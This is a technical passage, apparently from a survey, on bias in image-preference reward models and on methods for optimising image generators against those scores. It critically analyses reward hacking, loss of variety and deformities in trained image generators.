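Fine-tuning had little effect on the racial makeup of the videos. The White share was 89% for the base generator, 87% with HPS v2.0, 93% with HPS v2.1 and 88% with PickScore. These shares are converted from the figures that Cai and colleagues report, which show how far each group's share deviates from an equal split. The published deviations add up to zero across only the groups that appeared in the videos, which implies that the equal split was calculated from a different number of groups each time. That would explain why White people seem much less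 dominant in the published figures after training with HPS v2.0 or HPS v2.1. The small changes in share do not conflict with the large shifts that Abdel Magid and colleagues found when they started from images of other groups, because a generator that already shows White people in nine out of ten videos has little room to show more.

### Where the bias comes from

The most obvious source of the bias is the annotators. Cai and colleagues looked for pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. In HPD v2, people more often chose the man for 18 of 26 actions, and in Pick-a-Pic they more often chose the woman for 11 of 18. These results match the gender biases of HPS v2.0 and PickScore, respectively, but the evidence is weak. If each action were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of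 the time.

The paper also reports that White people appear in 43% of the preferred images in HPD v2 and 40% of those in Pick-a-Pic. This does not show that annotators preferred images of White people, because White people may appear just as often in the rejected images.

The image pool can create a bias even if every annotator judges only quality. If the better generators in a dataset produce images of men more often, those images will win more comparisons, and a reward model may learn to favour men. HPD v2 is particularly vulnerable to this because it mixes images from different generators with real photographs.

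To isolate the effect of the choices from that of the images, Cai and colleagues trained two reward models on the same 2.94 million image pairs. Each pair showed a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. One model learned from choices that always favored the man, and the other from choices that always favored the woman. The two models' preferences differed greatly, so the choices alone can determine the direction of the bias. But no real annotators choose so uniformly, and the experiment does not show how much of HPS v2.0's bias comes from its annotators.

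Some bias was present before preference training. CLIP ranked images of Black people last in the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, and optimising against CLIP alone turned over a third of the images of non-White people into images of White people. The occupational stereotypes may also come from the captioned images CLIP was trained on. HPS v2.0's preference for men seems to come from preference training, because CLIP scored men 0.07 standard deviations lower than women on the same test. Tracing the source of ImageReward's bias would require a separate comparison with BLIP, the model it started from.

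The test images are another possible source. If a generator draws White faces more cleanly than Black ones, even a fair judge of quality will rank the White faces higher. Agreement across three collections makes this less likely for Abdel Magid and colleagues' results but doesn't rule it out, because generators may share the same weakness. The audits could have checked this by having people rate the quality of the matched images and seeing whether the racial gap remained among images with equal ratings, but none of the three did.

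## Using the score to improve an image generator

A preference score can improve an existing generator's images, with or without further training. The gentlest method is to generate several images and keep the highest-scoring one. Stronger methods adjust each image's starting noise or change the generator's weights. The stronger the method, the more its images can differ from those the generator normally makes, which are the ones researchers usually test scores on.

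### Keeping the best of n images

Best-of-n selection generates n images for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues tried it with n = 100 on 100 prompts from Pick-a-Pic's test set. Expert annotators preferred the image PickScore selected to a single image generated from the plain prompt in 71.4% of comparisons.

The candidate images came from combining five starting noises with 20 prompt templates, some of which add phrases such as "award-winning, professional, highly detailed". PickScore therefore selected the wording as well as the noise, but the extra wording alone does not explain why its selections won. Its selections beat an image from a random template even more often, in 82.0% of comparisons, so the templates do not seem to have helped on average.

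Keeping the highest-scoring of n images helps only if the generator produces a good image among them. Suppose an image scores higher than a share q of the generator's images for a prompt. If it is one of the n, it is kept when the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability q^(n−1). Any of the n images could be this one, so selection makes it n · q^(n−1) times as likely to be the output as generating a single image would. This factor is at most n, so keeping the best of 100 can't make any image more than 100 times as likely.

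The average logarithm of this factor over the selected images is the KL divergence between them and the generator's ordinary images. If no two images have the same score, it equals

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the divergence never exceeds this value. With the natural logarithm, the bound is about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so going from 100 images to 1,000 adds only 2.3 nats. The bound assumes independent images from one distribution, but the PickScore test used five noises and 20 templates, so 3.6 nats is only a rough guide to that test.

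The drawback is the cost, since a user who wants one picture has to pay for a hundred.

### Optimising the starting noise

Best-of-n tries noises at random. If the score has a gradient, a program can instead calculate how to change the noise to raise the score. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, keep the generator frozen and repeat this update:

ε_new = ε + η · ∇_ε [K(ε) + Σ λᵢ Rᵢ(G(ε, p), p)]

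Here ε is the noise, p the prompt and G(ε, p) the resulting image. Each Rᵢ is a reward model with weight λᵢ, and η sets the size of the update. The term K(ε) keeps the noise close to what the generator saw in training:

K(ε) = (d − 1) ln‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

where d is the number of entries in the noise and ‖ε‖ is its length. K is highest when the length is √(d − 1), which is about the length of ordinary random noise. It does not restrict the direction of the noise, so the program can still find noise that random sampling would almost never produce.

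The gradient has to pass back through the generator, which is slow and unstable when the generator takes 50 steps. ReNO therefore uses generators that make an image in one step. It runs 50 updates and returns the highest-scoring image it found. This takes 20 to 50 seconds on an A100 GPU. DOODL, an earlier method that optimises the noise of a 50-step generator, took 20 minutes in the ReNO paper.

Eyring and colleagues compared how different rewards affected the generator SD-Turbo. They measured the LAION aesthetic score and how often objects had the requested colours, on a scale from 0 to 1.

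| Reward | Correct colours | LAION aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 5.65 |
| CLIP score | 0.66 | 5.48 |
| PickScore | 0.63 | 5.71 |
| HPS v2 | 0.64 | 5.75 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.78 | 5.70 |

PickScore and HPS v2 improved both the colours and the look of the images, while CLIP score and ImageReward improved the colours but made the images look somewhat worse. ImageReward's lead on colour may be partly an artefact, because the test measures colours with a version of BLIP, the model ImageReward started from. GenEval is a better check, which uses an object detector to test whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Using all four rewards together raised SD-Turbo's GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.62.

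People also preferred SD-Turbo's images with ReNO to those without it in 77% of comparisons, and to images from SDXL, a larger 50-step generator, in more than 60%. Images for the same prompt became more varied, which Eyring and colleagues had not expected.

The ReNO paper argues that a frozen generator should resist reward hacking as long as the noise stays close to ordinary noise. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO, the apparent race of people in images changed, so freezing the weights does not rule out unwanted changes.

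### Back-propagating the score into the weights

ReNO has to start again for every image. Training the generator against the score costs more at first, but afterwards the generator makes images at its usual speed. Xu and colleagues introduced the first method that sends the score's gradient into the weights, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL). It repeats four steps:

1. Update the weights on captioned images with the ordinary denoising loss from pretraining.
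2. Start a new image from random noise and denoise it to a random point between steps 30 and 40 of 40, without storing anything for the gradient.
3. Run one more step with gradients switched on, and use its noise estimate to jump straight to a finished image.
4. Score that image with ImageReward, convert the score into a loss, and change the weights to reduce the loss.

Xu and colleagues chose steps 30 to 40 based on a test in which they predicted the finished image at every step and scored it with ImageReward. Up to step 15, every prediction scored low. Between steps 15 and 30 some good images began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. A reward applied earlier would have carried little information about image quality. They picked a random step from this range because training was very unstable when they used only the last step.

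The pretraining loss is meant to prevent overfitting to ImageReward. Half of every batch of 128 is captioned images, so the generator continues to train on its original task while it learns to raise the score.

On 466 user prompts, annotators preferred ReFL's images to those from the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, 58.8% of the time. Xu and colleagues also tested RAFT, which repeatedly fine-tunes a generator on its own highest-scoring images, using new images each round. Its win rate fell from 49.9% after one round to 21.0% after three. Repeated selection can evidently make a generator worse even without gradients from the reward model, although a single round of best-of-n selection cannot move the output far from the base model's.

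Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) presented a simpler method, DRaFT, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. It finishes the image, scores it and sends the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps. To save memory, they trained only small added matrices (LoRA) and used gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed. They also tried sending the gradient back through only the last K steps. Another version, DRaFT-LV, adds a little noise to the finished image, removes it and repeats this with different noise, which gives a steadier gradient for about 10% more computation.

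| Training method | Average HPS v2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 26.95 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 30.33 |
| DRaFT, last 10 steps | 34.31 |
| DRaFT, last 5 steps | 35.00 |
| DRaFT, last step | 34.67 |
| DRaFT-LV | 35.36 |
| ReFL | 34.27 |

Following the gradient back through more steps made the result worse, because the gradients grew explosively. Training on the last step alone still changed the whole process, since the generator uses the same weights at every step. This worked well for Clark and colleagues, although Xu and colleagues had found it unstable. Clark and colleagues trained LoRA matrices and limited the size of the gradients, which may explain the difference.

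All of these runs trained directly on HPS v2, so their scores mostly reflect how strongly each method optimized HPS v2 and are weak evidence of image quality. DRaFT-LV's lead of 8.4 points over the base model implies that people would prefer its images 99.98% of the time. That is almost certainly too high, since even the most lopsided pair of generators in HPD v2's test set corresponds to a split of about 96 to 4. When Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore on the last step instead, the HPS v2 score rose by 1.8 points, compared with 7.7 points when they trained on HPS v2.

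Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, reached a different conclusion about how far back to go. Their method, AlignProp, picks a new random number of steps between 0 and 50 each time. When they always used all the steps, the generator collapsed within two passes through the data and produced the same image for every prompt. With the random number, the average HPS v2 score reached 33.0, compared with 31.4 for the last 10 steps and 29.1 for the last step alone. (These are their published figures multiplied by ten, to match the scale in the table.)

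Both papers found that always backpropagating through all 50 steps works badly, but their results differ on backpropagating through only the last step. DRaFT scored 34.67 this way, higher than AlignProp's best score, so using only the last step can work well with suitable settings. The two results come from different prompts, base models and training lengths, so they do not show which method is better.

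AlignProp would need about 1 terabyte of GPU memory to store everything for 50 steps. LoRA halves this, and checkpointing reduces it to 15 GB, which fits on a single GPU. Prabhudesai and colleagues also ran a human study with 500 responses per question. People judged AlignProp's images higher in quality than the base model's in 79.2% of comparisons and more consistent with the prompt in 65.6%.

### Treating denoising as a series of decisions

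Back-propagation cannot use rewards that have no gradient, such as object counts or written verdicts. Reinforcement learning can, because it uses only the reward's value, but it also requires the probability that the generator would produce each image. Xu and colleagues thought this requirement ruled out the usual algorithms, because a diffusion model does not provide that probability.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids the problem by treating every denoising step as a separate decision. The method is called DDPO. At each step, the situation is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the decision is the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler draws that image from a normal distribution around the network's prediction, so its probability is easy to calculate. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score of the finished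 image. The gradient of the average reward is

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

Here c is the prompt, xₜ the image at step t, x₀ the finished image, r its score, and E the average over many images. For a normal distribution, the gradient of log p with respect to the prediction points towards the image the sampler drew. The update therefore moves each prediction towards the image drawn from it, more strongly when the finished image scored well.

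After one update, the stored images no longer come from the current generator. To use them again, DDPO multiplies each term by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one. It also limits this ratio so a single batch cannot move the generator too far.

*DPOK* (2023) uses the same kind of gradient, on the grounds that back-propagating through all the steps takes too much memory and may be unstable. It adds a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images is hard to calculate, so DPOK penalises the sum of the divergences at each step, which is always at least as large.

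These methods learn slowly because the score rates the finished image without indicating how to improve it. On the same four GPUs, AlignProp reached an average HPS v2 score of 28 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. That target is only slightly above the base model's 27.4, so the comparison covers a small improvement. Clark and colleagues found that their method was more than 200 times as fast as DDPO when training against the LAION aesthetic predictor.

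### Comparing images within a group

The formula above uses raw scores, which may not be comparable between prompts. If every score is positive, it also pushes the generator towards all its images, including the bad ones, and relies on the good ones to push harder. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm first developed for language models, replaces the score with a comparison. It generates a group of images from one prompt and calculates an advantage for each:

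advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four images of a castle score 21.0, 21.2, 21.4 and 22.0. Their average is 21.4 and their standard deviation is 0.37.

| Score | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 21.0 | −0.4 | −1.07 |
| 21.2 | −0.2 | −0.53 |
| 21.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 22.0 | +0.6 | +1.60 |

Training makes the steps behind the fourth image more likely and those behind the first two less likely. The third image has no direct effect. Any offset in scores between prompts cancels out, because all the images in a group share a prompt.

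Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in score. Scores of 21.00, 21.02, 21.04 and 21.10 would give exactly the same advantages as those in the first group, although under the Bradley-Terry model the best image would have only a 52% chance of beating the worst, compared with 73% in the first group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a cause of reward hacking, which they try to reduce by using pairwise comparisons as rewards.

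For each image i and denoising step t, training then maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − η, 1 + η) · A)

where A is the image's advantage, ρ is the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one, and η limits how much a change in that ratio can count. The average of these terms, minus a KL penalty, is the full objective. As *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out, the advantage is the same for every step of an image. If a castle has a fine composition and a melted tower, the steps that set the composition and those that drew the tower all get the same credit.

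GRPO needs random steps, and many newer generators, including the FLUX models, do not take any. They use flow matching, in which a noisy image is a mixture of (1 − t) parts finished image and t parts noise. The network predicts the velocity, which is the noise minus the finished image, and the sampler follows it from t = 1 to t = 0. Once the starting noise is drawn, every step is fixed, so GRPO has no alternative steps to make more or less likely.

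*Flow-GRPO* (2025) adds randomness back without changing which images the generator tends to produce. For a step of size h, the new rule is

xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h · (v + σ²/(2t) · n) + σ√h · ε

Here v is the predicted velocity, ε is fresh random noise and σ sets how much fresh noise to add. The quantity n = xₜ + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image. The rule removes a little more of the estimated noise than usual and replaces it with fresh noise. Flow-GRPO also speeds up training by using fewer denoising steps than in normal use.

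*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO raised a generator's GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95% and its accuracy at rendering text from 59% to 92%. The rewards in these runs were programs that check the same abilities, so the results show how well the algorithm optimises a reliable reward, but not whether it would improve a generator as much using a preference score.

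*DanceGRPO* (2025) applies the same approach to diffusion and flow-matching models, for both images and video. It reports improvements of up to 181% on benchmarks that include HPS v2.1 and CLIP score. These percentages are hard to interpret because a preference score has no natural zero, and because DanceGRPO also used some of the benchmark scores as rewards.

### DiffusionNFT

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) doesn't need random steps or their probabilities. It generates images with any sampler, scores them, adds noise to the finished images and trains the network to remove it, much as in pretraining. Unlike pretraining, it learns from bad images as well as good ones. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) describes this as splitting the generator's images into a positive and a negative set. Each image has a weight r between 0 and 1, and counts toward the positive set with weight r and the negative set with weight 1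 − r.

Let v_old be the velocity predicted by the generator that made the images, v_θ the prediction of the model in training, and v the correct velocity for the image and the added noise. DiffusionNFT forms two mixtures:

v⁺ = (1 − β)v_old + βv_θ

v⁻ = (1 + β)v_old − βv_θ

and minimises

r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

At the start of an update, v_θ equals v_old, and the gradient with respect to v_θ is 2β(2r − 1)(v_old − v). Gradient descent therefore moves the prediction towards v for an image with r = 1, away from v equally strongly for one with r = 0, and not at all for one with r = 0.5.

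Ban and colleagues turn advantages into weights by dividing them by 10, adding 0.5 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. The four castles would get weights of 0.39, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.66. But they compute the standard deviation over the whole batch instead of each group, so a group with nearly equal scores gets weights near 0.5 if the scores for other prompts in the batch differ more.

*DiffusionNFT* reports up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO, but the method still needs many images. Ban and colleagues generate 24 images for each of 48 prompts at every training step. To reduce the computation, they use 10 denoising steps and images of 512 × 512 pixels, compared with 50 steps and 1,024 × 1,024 pixels in normal use.

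### Cost, gradients and strength

| Method | What it changes | Needs the score's gradient | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Nothing | No | n images for every image kept |
| ReNO | Starting noise | Yes | 20 to 50 seconds per image |
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | Weights | Yes | Memory for gradients during training |
| DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | Weights | No | Many scored images, with the probability of each step |
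| DiffusionNFT | Weights | No | Many scored images |

For a small reward model such as PickScore, back-propagation is usually the fastest way to raise the score. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) finds that it often reaches higher scores as well. But raising the score quickly helps only while a higher score means a better image. Reinforcement learning has become popular since 2025 partly because it can combine a preference score with rewards that have no gradient, such as object counts. Reinforcement learning also avoids back-propagating through a reward model with billions of parameters.

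Unlike best-of-n, methods that change the generator's weights have no built-in limit on how far they can move it from the base model. The distance depends on the length of training and on safeguards such as KL penalties, so a slow method can end up as far from the base model as a fast one. Diffusion-DPO trains the generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

Optimizing heavily for a preference score alone helped early versions of Stable Diffusion, but it seems to do little for stronger generators. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with DiffusionNFT, using only a preference score as the reward. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained model's images to the base model's 50.7% of the time when the score came from the Arena reward model and 46.1% when it came from PickScore. For Ideogram 4, a stronger generator, the win rates were 26.6% and 33.4%. A vision-language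 model made these judgements, while people judged the earlier generators, so the results are not directly comparable.

Combining the preference score with checks on the image's content worked much better. In blind votes by Arena users, the final version of FLUX.2-dev scored 69 Elo points higher than the base model, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

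## Recognising when a generator exploits the score

Selecting or training for a high score favours good images, but also images whose scores are too high, so the score overstates the improvement even if its errors are random. Training can do more harm than selection because it can lead the generator to produce kinds of images that the reward model never learned to score accurately.

### How selection picks up errors

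Write the score of an image as

score = quality + error

An image's score is the sum of its quality, which is how good people would find it on average, and the reward model's error. Suppose that, across the images a generator makes for one prompt, quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances add, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. This score ranks the better of two random images higher 75% of the time, which is not unusually bad.

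If we now keep the highest-scoring of 100 images, its expected score is 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55, because the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Quality and error enter the score in the same way, so on average each contributes half of this, or 1.77. A perfect judge choosing from the same 100 images would have gained 2.51 in quality.

| Images to choose from | Average gain in score | Average gain in quality |
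|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

If the variances differ, error makes up the same share of the gain as it does of the total variance. For example, if the error variance is 0.25 out of a total of 1.25, a fifth of the gain would be error.

In this model, quality keeps rising as there are more images to choose from, though more slowly than the score. The model explains why a higher score overstates the improvement, but not why images sometimes get worse.

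### Why training can make images worse

The model above assumes that errors follow the same distribution however far the generator moves. But *GARDO* (2025) points out that learned rewards such as ImageReward and HPSv3 are accurate only within the distribution of their training data. Selecting among a generator's images rarely yields one far from its ordinary output. Under the model's assumptions, finding an image that scores eight standard deviations above average would take about a quadrillion attempts. Training, however, changes what the generator makes, so images that the base model would almost never produce can become its usual output.

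Suppose that making colours more vivid by an amount *a* raises the score by *a*, but changes the true quality by *a* − *a*²/4. At *a* = 0.5, the score rises by 0.5 and quality by 0.44, so a reward model tested on such images looks accurate. Quality peaks at *a* = 2, returns to its starting value at *a* = 4, and is 3 below that value at *a* = 6. The score keeps rising throughout, so it gives the training program no signal to stop at 2.

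Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*) add that some prompts have less room for improvement than others. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest scores differed between prompts. A plain pencil sketch, for instance, may never score as high as a fantasy landscape. Once the generator draws the sketch as well as it can, only exploiting errors in the reward model will raise the score further.

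Ba and colleagues blame the shared target value in the usual training loss. However, the target in their formula is a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient. A more convincing explanation is that the loss keeps rewarding a higher score on every prompt, even where no real improvement is left.

### Training one generator on different rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same generator on several rewards to compare what goes wrong. They used Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek that builds an image from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise. They applied reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

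- HPS v2
- Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check for the requested objects
- ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt
- HPS v2 and Grounding DINO together

During training, they tracked these scores along with others that they had not used as rewards, including PickScore.

Each reward mainly improved the measures most similar to it. Training on HPS v2 raised HPS v2 and the LAION aesthetic score, but lowered the scores for correct objects and for matching the prompt. Training on the detector or on ORM did the reverse. PickScore did not rise consistently in any run. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS v2 run because the measures began to collapse soon afterwards.

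The images changed to reflect the rewards. HPS v2 led to striking backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while the detector and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining HPS v2 with the detector made training steadier, but the images still looked saturated and unrealistic.

All four runs also produced deformed images, with bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues treat these deformities as a universal form of reward hacking, but their measurements show only that the rewards failed to remove the deformities, not that training caused them. A score they built to detect deformities did not meaningfully improve in any run.

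### Testing rewards on deformed images

To test whether the rewards could detect these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same prompt, and people had marked one as clean and the other as deformed. A reward received one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Deformed image higher | Accuracy |
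|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so HPS v2 did no better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor did worse than guessing, so training on it could encourage deformities. Grounding DINO and ORM seldom gave the higher score to the deformed image, but they scored both images the same in about seven out of ten pairs. If a detector finds a chair in both pictures and scores them equally, the score doesn't reward the generator for drawing the legs properly.

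ImageReward's better result may come from its annotators, who marked malformed bodies before ranking the images.

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own addition. It asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and computes

artefact score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

A program improved the instruction using about 200 labelled images, while the model's weights stayed fixed. It started from a simple question, collected images the model judged wrongly, had a language model explain the mistakes and rewrite the instruction, and kept the versions that worked best. The final instruction covers irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The paper does not report whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used for this tuning, so the 80% may be too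 high for new images.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each training setup. One of their tests was WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges images generated from prompts that require general knowledge. For example, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes.

| Generator and reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
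| Janus-Pro-1B, no training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS v2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPS v2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, no training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS v2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS v2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

HPS v2 improved the smaller generator on all three measures. It raised the larger generator's aesthetics but lowered its realism and match to the prompt. The larger, stronger generator probably had fewer easy improvements left, which fits the poor results Ban and colleagues got from training strong generators on a preference score alone.

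Adding ArtifactReward raised realism for both generators with every reward tested. It usually lowered the aesthetic rating, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. The larger generator still matched the prompt slightly less well than its untrained version, so removing deformities did not undo all the damage.

All these results come from automatic judges. Hong and colleagues report no blind comparisons in which people choose between the trained and untrained generators. GPT-4o is at least a different model from the one behind ArtifactReward, so the gain in realism is not just a higher score from the model used in training.

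### Loss of variety

Exploitation can also make a generator's images more alike. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to score higher on the LAION aesthetic predictor, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The images improved at first, then became nearly identical.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the predictor during training, did not prevent the collapse even at a rate of 95%. Rewarding differences between the images in a batch made them more varied, but also lowered their aesthetic scores and could make them overly stylised.

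Clark and colleagues took the collapse as a sign of faults in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that it would happen even with a perfect reward. If one image has the highest score for a prompt, the generator with the highest possible average score makes only that image. Dropout cannot prevent this, because it only replaces the reward with another that has its own highest-scoring image.

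Loss of variety does not prove that the score is wrong, but it matters to a user who wants several different ideas for a picture. People who judge one pair of images at a time may never notice it.

Faults in the score help determine what the images converge on. Clark and colleagues trained generators on the same animal prompts with three different rewards and got clearly different styles. HPS v2 made the images more colourful and less photorealistic. A generator trained on a mixture of PickScore, HPS v2 and the aesthetic predictor sometimes added rich detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. But the same generator almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the base model did so less than half the time. Training can therefore improve the images for some prompts while the generator exploits the score on others.

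Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured the loss of variety. They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1 with two reinforcement learning methods and tested it on 3,200 prompts that asked for particular kinds of people, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tones.

| Measure | Base model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
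|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 (the reward) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.703 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |
| Coverage of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Variation in layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Variation in photographic tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

With Flow-GRPO, coverage of artistic styles fell by three-quarters. The prompts specified this variety, so the trained generators were also failing to follow instructions. For example, they gave different people nearly the same face and kept their usual look when the prompt specified black and white.

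PickScore and ImageReward hardly changed, while accuracy on GenEval's object checks fell by about 14 percentage points. A developer who checked only other preference scores would have seen that they were not improving, but would have missed that the generator had become much worse at following prompts.

Faces can converge in other ways too, as in the shifts in apparent race and gender that Abdel Magid and colleagues found.

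### Whether reward gradients make exploitation worse

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) suggests that methods using the reward's gradient, such as ReFL and DRaFT, are more prone to reward hacking. A plausible reason is that the gradient shows which changes to the pixels raise the score fastest, whether or not people would see them as improvements. Reinforcement learning only makes the generator's existing images more or less likely, so the generator has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it.

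*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) compares this exploitation to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier give a wrong answer. Clark and colleagues deliberately produced a related effect by using DRaFT to make images of animals such as mice that a classifier would label as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures.

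Kim and Sim tested the idea by measuring how sharply the score drops when the image changes slightly in the worst direction:

sharpness = r(x) − r(x − ρ · g/‖g‖)

Here r is the reward, x the image, g the reward's gradient with respect to the image and ρ the size of the change. High sharpness means that a small change to the pixels can remove much of the score. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPS v2 with DRaFT, and sharpness was tracked alongside PickScore and ImageReward, which stood in for human judgement. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward.

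These correlations fit the explanation but do not prove it, because many things change together during training. Kim and Sim's other results also vary by method. On HPD v2 prompts, AlignProp raised HPS v2.1 by 1.4 points while PickScore fell by 0.3. ReFL raised HPS v2.1 by 11.4 points and PickScore by 1.4. Both methods use gradients, so using gradients does not always lower the other scores.

Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with five methods, including their own version of reinforcement learning. They had people compare images from their method with images from each of the other four on 400 prompts.

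| Method | Uses the reward's gradient | ImageReward score | Rank by human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | No | 0.845 | 1 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.438 | 2 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest score but ranked fourth when people judged the images. Zhang and colleagues show overly detailed images with fine-grained noise from both ReFL and DRaFT. ReFL's low rank may reflect how strongly it optimised the score rather than its use of gradients.

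Comparing DRaFT with Zhang and colleagues' method is fairer because the two had nearly equal scores. People preferred Zhang and colleagues' method, which does not use reward gradients. However, that method also kept training on captioned images with the ordinary denoising loss, which DRaFT does not do, and this safeguard could explain the difference. RAFT does not use reward gradients either, and it came last.

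Avoiding the reward model's gradients does not prevent exploitation. The reinforcement learning methods DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO do not use these gradients, yet both made FLUX.1-dev's images less varied and less accurate. Hong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) found over-optimisation in reinforcement learning too, and linked it partly to primacy bias, a network's tendency to rely too heavily on what it learned early in training.

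Conversely, Chen and colleagues' own method back-propagates through a corrected version of HPS v2.1, and its images covered more artistic styles than the base model's (0.253 against 0.179). The choice of reward can evidently matter more than whether the method uses the reward's gradient.

Gradient methods often raise the score in fewer steps, so they can start exploiting its errors sooner, but nobody has shown that they do more damage for the same increase in score. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) goes beyond this evidence when it states that a higher risk of reward hacking is a general drawback of gradient methods.

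### Signs of exploitation

Exploitation looks different from case to case. *PAST* (2026) lists distorted structures, lost detail and uniform patterns, while Zhang and colleagues saw too much detail. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) adds repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. Developers therefore need to compare several measures throughout training.

Training that leads a generator to exploit the score can look harmless at first. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP score alone, CLIP score had risen by 3.4% after 200 steps, while HPS had fallen by less than 0.1%. By step 300, CLIP score was up by 6.6% and HPS was down by 2.6%.

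The average score can also rise while some images get much worse. If 90 images gain one point each and 10 lose five, the average rises by 0.4. Ba and colleagues therefore calculate the joint domination rate, the share of images that beat the baseline on every score. With their own method, 48% of images beat it on two scores and 17% on four.

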